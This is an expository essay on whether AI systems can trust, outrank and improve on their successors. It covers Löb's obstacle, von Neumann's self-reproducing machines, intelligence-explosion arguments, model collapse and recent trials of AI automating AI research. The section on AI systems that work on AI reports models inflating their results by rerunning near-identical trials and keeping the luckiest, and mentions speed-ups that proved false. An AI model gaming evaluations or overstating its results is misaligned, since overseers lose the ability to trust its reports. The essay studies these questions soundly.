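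The theorem does not apply if two creators each write half of Y's code and keep it secret from the other. They may trust each other enough to trust Y, but neither knows the whole code, so nothing prevents Y from outranking both. However, if a single agent created both of them and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would still rank below that agent.

For a trained neural network, the assumption about code holds in a sense. The developers have every weight, and the theorem requires only that a perfect reasoner could understand the weights. The developers mostly don't understand them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, writes that even the engineers who design a system often cannot follow its thinking except by reading the reasoning it writes down. The assumption of known truthfulness clearly fails, because language models say false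 things. Even if a future model never made a mistake, its developers would have only test results as evidence of that, not a proof.

The theorem still allows a creator to make something that outranks it, if the creator doesn't have to know that its creation is truthful. Suppose X picks a program at random and builds a child that assumes the program belongs on the scale. Usually the child will be wrong. But some programs do belong on the scale and have ranks at least as high as X's, and if X picks one of these, the child is truthful and outranks X. X knows the child's code but can't know that the guess was right. Alexander points out that randomness doesn't help a creator that must have this knowledge. If X knew that the child would be truthful whichever program came up, every possible child would rank below X.

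Whether the line must end depends on how much each creator has to know about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved a similar result for formal theories, which are systems of axioms. Their result concerns statements that every set of whole numbers has some property. Such statements can express that a program belongs on Alexander's scale. If theories are all correct about these statements and all contain a certain basic theory, they cannot form an endless sequence in which each one proves that the next is correct about them. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that an endless sequence is possible if each theory only has to prove that the next one is correct whenever the next one proves that some program stops. The theories in that sequence still get weaker in one sense.

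### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related problem for agents that build successors or rewrite themselves. A hypothetical agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

The successor will act only when T proves that an action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe. But the agent's own proofs are also in T, so T would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

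The logician Martin Löb had shown that no consistent system of this kind can do so. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove this conditional for the statement 0 = 1, and it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

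Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that if φ has a proof in T then φ is true, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that T has no proof of φ. It also proves that if T has no proof of φ, then adding the assumption that φ is false creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that T contradicts the assumption that φ is false, so T proves φ.

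The agent can still trust a successor that reasons with a weaker system. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post whose author doubts that the obstacle is serious, reports Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's conclusion that an agent can prove another agent's conclusions true only if the other agent reasons with a strictly weaker system. This limit applies to a person who builds an AI system as well as to an AI system that builds another.

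Suppose the first agent has ordinary arithmetic plus 100 extra axioms, each asserting that everything provable from arithmetic and the earlier axioms is true. It can approve a successor with 99 of the axioms, which can approve one with 98, and so on. After 100 generations the last agent has only ordinary arithmetic. A longer line of successors needs stronger assumptions at the start. An anonymous reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* describes working software that supports towers of proof checkers, each checking proofs about the next. How tall the tower can be depends on how strong an assumption about infinite sets the user will accept.

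In a paper introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued that an agent able to predict each action of a smarter successor would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. It means that the agent can't avoid the problem by working out and checking its successor's actions in advance. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves in their heads, or they would have been world-class players, but they knew that its moves would be aimed at winning. Fallenstein and Soares thought that an agent has to reason about its successors in similarly general terms. They studied formal proofs because these were the best available model of such reasoning, but thought it unlikely that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

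An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. It proves that its successor will either press the button or ensure that a later agent does, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either permit this endless postponement or prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe changes. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, one of the early ways around Löb's theorem led to endless postponement, while two others avoided it.

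Löb's theorem can even help agents with equally strong proof systems trust each other on particular claims. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. Let φ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove φ. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that covers everything the other agent might ever prove.

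### Trust without a complete guarantee

Programmers often prove particular facts about particular programs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a system accept changes to itself only if they come with proofs. A language model or a person can suggest a change and supply the proof, and nobody has to trust either, because a small independent checker examines the proof.

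In Amin's main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the proof must show that whatever worked before a change still works the same way. One permitted change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that 2 applied to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 still gives 3. A change that doubled every numerical result would fail because no such proof exists for it. Such a proof does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because it establishes only one stated property of each change, not that the new version is right about everything.

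Any automatic check must either approve some changes that are not improvements or reject some that are. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple measure of success, in which a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0, so it scores 0. The proposed replacement works out whether the checker will accept it, then prints 0 if so and 1 if not. If the checker accepts the replacement, it has approved a program that still scores 0, and if it rejects the replacement, it has turned down one that scores 1. A cautious checker can still avoid approving any bad changes, but it will miss some good ones.

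An agent can also settle for being fairly sure. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) stays within logic and gives two sets of axioms for knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle, unlike the most popular axioms. But using probabilities is more natural. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch proofs that certain agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best would see no advantage in rewriting their own later decisions.

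These proofs need strong assumptions. In the most realistic of them, a rewrite can change only one decision, and the agent must rate its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say such results are far from being practical advice.

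Unlike proof, high probability leaves small doubts that add up over generations. If each generation has an independent 99.9 percent chance of preserving whatever made the first one trustworthy, the chance that all of the first 1,000 do so is about 37 percent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It concludes that the formal obstacles constrain how systems can improve themselves but do not prevent them from doing so.

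In practice people mostly rely on track records. Levine mentions trading programs that outperform human traders although their creators cannot say why they make money. If a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases of the same kind. This test requires no knowledge of the system's code, and it works just as well if the system is much more capable than whoever is counting the mistakes.

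But the record covers only cases like those in the test, and only what the test measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on a time-limited test and lowers the true score. Their result is mathematical, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a less extreme mismatch in programs that edit their own code. The versions that scored best on programming tests did not necessarily have the most potential for further improvement.

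Proof and track record therefore suit different questions. A proof that a hospital program never exceeds a maximum dose covers every patient, including those unlike any it has treated before, but it does not show that the program chooses good treatments. A good record with past patients is some evidence that it does. The father in the chess example cannot prove that his child's judgement of a position is sound, but if she beats him in 90 of their next 100 games, he will know that she plays better than he does. She can become that good without his having a proof.

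## What happens over many generations

Once the daughter plays better than her father, she may teach children of her own. If every generation improved on the last by as much as she did, the family would eventually produce a world champion. But her methods may not produce any further improvement, and if her children only copy what she remembers of her own lessons, the family's play may get worse. AI developers face the same uncertainty, because AI systems now help design their successors and write some of the text those successors learn from.

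### Von Neumann's threshold

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which combines his 1949 lectures with an unfinished manuscript, the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that two opposite views of this question can each seem obvious. One is that each generation must be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as assembly instructions. The other is that complexity can increase over generations, because the living things around us descended from much simpler ones.

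He thought both views were right, depending on how complicated the machine is. Below a certain threshold, a machine can build only simpler machines, but above it a machine can build others at least as complicated as itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of basic parts, such as girders, switches and muscles.

To show that machines don't have to build simpler machines, he combined three of them:

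- A reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- B copies descriptions.
- C has B copy a description and has A build the machine it describes. It then attaches the spare copy to the new machine and sets the pair loose.

Let φ(X) be the description of X. If we give A + B + C a description of itself, it builds another A + B + C with the same description attached, so it has reproduced. Now let D be any other machine, such as a chess computer, and add it to the description:

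(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The parent has no chess computer, but the child has one and will pass it on. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, the fundamental idea was to use the description twice: it is followed as instructions, and it is also copied without being interpreted. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on.

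This refutes the claim that a machine can't build anything with more parts than it has. But somebody had to design the chess computer and write the longer description, and von Neumann conceded that a description is as complex as the machine it describes. The increase also happens only once, because the new machine will build exact copies of itself.

A further increase requires a change in the description, and von Neumann considered changes made by random mutation. An error in the part describing D gives the child a slightly different D, which its descendants inherit, while an error in the part describing A, B or C usually leaves the child unable to reproduce. He did not show that the altered chess computers would play better, and without selection most would presumably play worse.

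He did not prove that there is a threshold either. He admitted that his idea of complication was vague, and said that nobody could define it properly before studying more examples. In the manuscript he listed five questions, the last of which was whether machines could evolve into more complicated and more efficient types. He expected to answer it only in part, because "efficiency" also lacked a clear definition. So he removed one reason for thinking that every line of machines must decline, but he did not show that any line would keep improving. (Henrich's model of copied skills does give a formula for its threshold, the number of learners above which a skill improves.)

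### From one gain to an explosion

Von Neumann's machine carries out a design that somebody gave it, but I. J. Good's 1965 argument is about machines that design better machines. He imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual task. Suppose this machine is the best that people can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself with the same time and resources. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and so on.

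One weakness of this argument is that Good compared his machine with individuals, but large teams build AI systems. A machine could outperform every engineer on a team and still be unable to replace the team, though its owners might solve this by running thousands of copies.

A more serious weakness is that the argument shows only that each gain is greater than zero. Suppose the first machine is 10 points better than its creators, by some measure, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however many generations there are. If r is 1, the total reaches 500 points after 50 generations, and if r is 1.1, it reaches about 11,600. Good's conclusion requires something like the last case.

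In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the premises that would rule out the first. One is that people will create human-level AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method. If people have better sex, Chalmers wrote, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". According to The New Atlantis's report on a talk he gave in 2009, he didn't think copying a human brain into a computer was an extendible method either.

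Another premise is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Each generation can then improve on its creator by at least as much as the first did, so r is at least 1. After enough steps, the line reaches systems as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers added the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. (Alexander's theorem about ranks does not rule out such a line, because it covers only creators that know their creation's code and know that it is truthful.)

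Chalmers made the argument valid, but the premise about proportionate gains now carries most of the weight, and it is an empirical claim.

### Why the gains might shrink

Researchers usually find the easier ideas first. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady only because the semiconductor industry kept hiring. If AI research is similar, each generation of systems will have to be much better at research than the last to produce the same gain.

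In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, separates the idea's claims. It predicts that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. Evidence that machines have improved themselves once or twice doesn't by itself support either prediction. With r at 0.5, machines would improve themselves in every generation, but their total improvement would stay limited.

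Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of intelligence from which a mind can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. People might be able to build a machine as intelligent as they are, and that machine might be able to build another, without either being able to build something better. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but Hall observed that they will never create even a chimp-level AI. Human learning may also have a limit, and we might not notice it.

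For decades, experience in AI supported the pessimists. Douglas Lenat's program AM, written in the 1970s, invented mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko could also revise its own rules for inventing them. Both started well but then stalled. So many learning programs did the same that some researchers spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of expecting a machine to improve itself without limit.

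Hall reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because of science. Each scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but Hall saw no limit to what the scientific community can learn over the centuries. He argued that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can build a community of such machines. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that many minds can do no more than one. But scientists needed instruments and experiments as well as thought to get from Newton to quantum physics, so we can infer little from the history of science about a machine that only rewrites itself.

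A machine's data limits it even if its reasoning is perfect. Suppose it has seen 100 tosses of a coin and has to estimate how often the coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads about half the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Once the machine makes the best use of the 100 tosses, no redesign will reduce this error, and it needs 400 tosses to halve it. Even if the machine can redesign itself in an afternoon, someone still has to toss the coin another 300 times. Similarly, a drug trial takes months however clever its designers are, although clever designers may need fewer trials.

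This objection applies to contingent facts, which a reasoner cannot work out from what it already knows. It is much weaker in mathematics, and AI research falls between the two. Whether a new training method works probably follows from mathematics, but in practice researchers find out by training a model and measuring the result, which takes computing power and time.

### Model collapse

A line of creators can also get steadily worse. Suppose adult heights average 170 centimetres with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 centimetres. A very simple model fits a bell curve to ten heights drawn at random from the true curve. The next model fits its own curve to ten heights drawn from the first model's curve, and so on. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it starts at 100. After k generations of the standard fitting method, it averages:

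average variance = 100 × (9/10)ᵏ

After 20 generations the variance is about 12 square centimetres, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 centimetres. After 50 generations the standard deviation is about 0.7 centimetres. The centre of the curve also drifts. In the end, the model predicts nearly the same height for everyone, and that height is typically as far from 170 centimetres as the height of a person picked at random.

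The variance shrinks because the model measures the spread around the average of its own ten heights, which is at least as close to them as the true average. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 10/9. This keeps the average variance across many such lines steady, but only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. In a typical line, it still falls by about 11 percent per generation. Larger samples slow the decay but don't stop it. With 1,000 heights per generation and no correction, the variance takes about 700 generations to halve.

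In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models decay in a similar way when each is trained on the previous one's output, which they called model collapse. It was the first widely noted result of this kind. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Unusual content tended to disappear first, and later models produced more and more nonsense. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

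Shumailov and colleagues also found that the decline was much smaller when every generation's training data included a random tenth of the original text. The same remedy works for heights. If each model is trained on the same ten real heights and ten generated by its predecessor, the variance settles at about 97 percent of the variance among the real ten.

Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers would be more likely to add new data to old than to throw the old data away. They analysed models that fit a linear formula to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's data is added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's, even though the original data makes up a shrinking share of the total. Their experiments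 with language models and image generators were consistent with this.

A verifier can also prevent collapse. Suppose each model gets 5 percent of its predecessor's right answers wrong and never corrects an inherited mistake. After 20 generations, 36 percent of the answers are right. Now suppose each model makes several attempts at every question, and a verifier deletes the wrong answers before the next model trains. If at least one attempt at each question is right, every generation starts from a full set of right answers and scores 95 percent. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse, both in a mathematical task and in summarising news. But a verifier does not necessarily preserve variety. For example, a program that deleted impossible heights would not stop the bell curve from narrowing.

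By 2026 developers were deliberately training models on large amounts of AI-generated data, and their models kept improving. AlphaProof trained on a hundred million formal proofs that it generated with a proof checker. Collapse still happens when nobody checks the data. R-Zero's answering model, which trained on its own most common answers, peaked in the fourth round and then declined. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese survey of self-improving systems by the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), says that the verifier limits how far these systems can improve, and that progress came first in mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to score.

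Whether a line of learners improves or decays therefore depends on whether each generation gets something that its predecessor did not make. Real heights, original Wikipedia text and the results of chess games, which the rules decide, all meet this condition. A fixed stock of original data can stop a line of models from getting worse, but there is no particular reason to expect models that only imitate it to keep improving. A test that each generation can pass more often than the last lets the line improve, at least until a model passes every time or learns to cheat. A family that hands down chess advice will probably forget some of it if each generation only repeats what its parents said, but the family can improve for generations if its members also play games and keep the advice that wins.

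### AI systems that work on AI

Developers can test an idea about AI by training a model with it, so an AI system that does AI research can get results from outside itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a trial of this by Epoch AI, a research group. Two leading models each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

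OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still did not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will be nearly two points above average even if the method is useless. Owen and Bye report that both models recognised that repeating runs this way would inflate their scores. A successor that relied on such a result would inherit a method that does nothing.

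*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies. The researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

AI systems do better when a computer can score every attempt, as it could for the nine copies of Claude that worked on weak-to-strong training. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the start-up Weco reported that one of its agents spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and produced a version that beat one engineers had tuned for two years, though some of the apparent speed-ups along the way were false. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Training a smaller model this way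 is impressive engineering, but it doesn't show that a system could build something better than itself.

These trials test AI systems working alone. To find out how much they help human researchers, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, though this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

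A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the average penalty for failing to predict text. Its chief scientist published the record in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent a year.

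Something evidently changed in early 2026, and AI speeding up research is one possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had already built up. This second explanation seems to me at least as likely as the first, and both could be partly true.

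Pretraining loss is also only a partial measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also stressed that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Broader measures of capability do not show the sudden change seen in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

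### Will the gains compound?

If AI doubles the pace of AI research once, progress is faster but not necessarily explosive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He asks whether the loop could speed up by itself if computing power stayed the same.

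Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 10-point rise in capability supplies 20 percent more research labour. Because experiments also need computing power, total research effort rises by only 12 percent, which raises capability by another 8 points. Each gain is then 0.8 times the last, and their total never exceeds 50 points. If the extra effort led to 11 points instead of 8, each gain would be larger than the last. The ratio between successive gains is a measurable form of Chalmers's premise about proportionate gains.

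After reading METR's report, Davidson thought the first stage was much stronger than he had believed, and the other two slightly stronger. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit progress to several times today's pace, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

A related objection is that some new methods help only when developers also use more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in very large ones. Researchers who measured only the large runs would overestimate how much progress better ideas can bring without more computing power. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing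 power grows by a limited amount in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Others expect more. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

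These forecasts could be right, but they extend a short and disputed trend, and much of the evidence for that trend comes from tasks with clear answers. A thousand AI systems doing research could propose far more training methods than a human team, but they would need either enough computing power to test them or a way to tell from small experiments which will work in large models.
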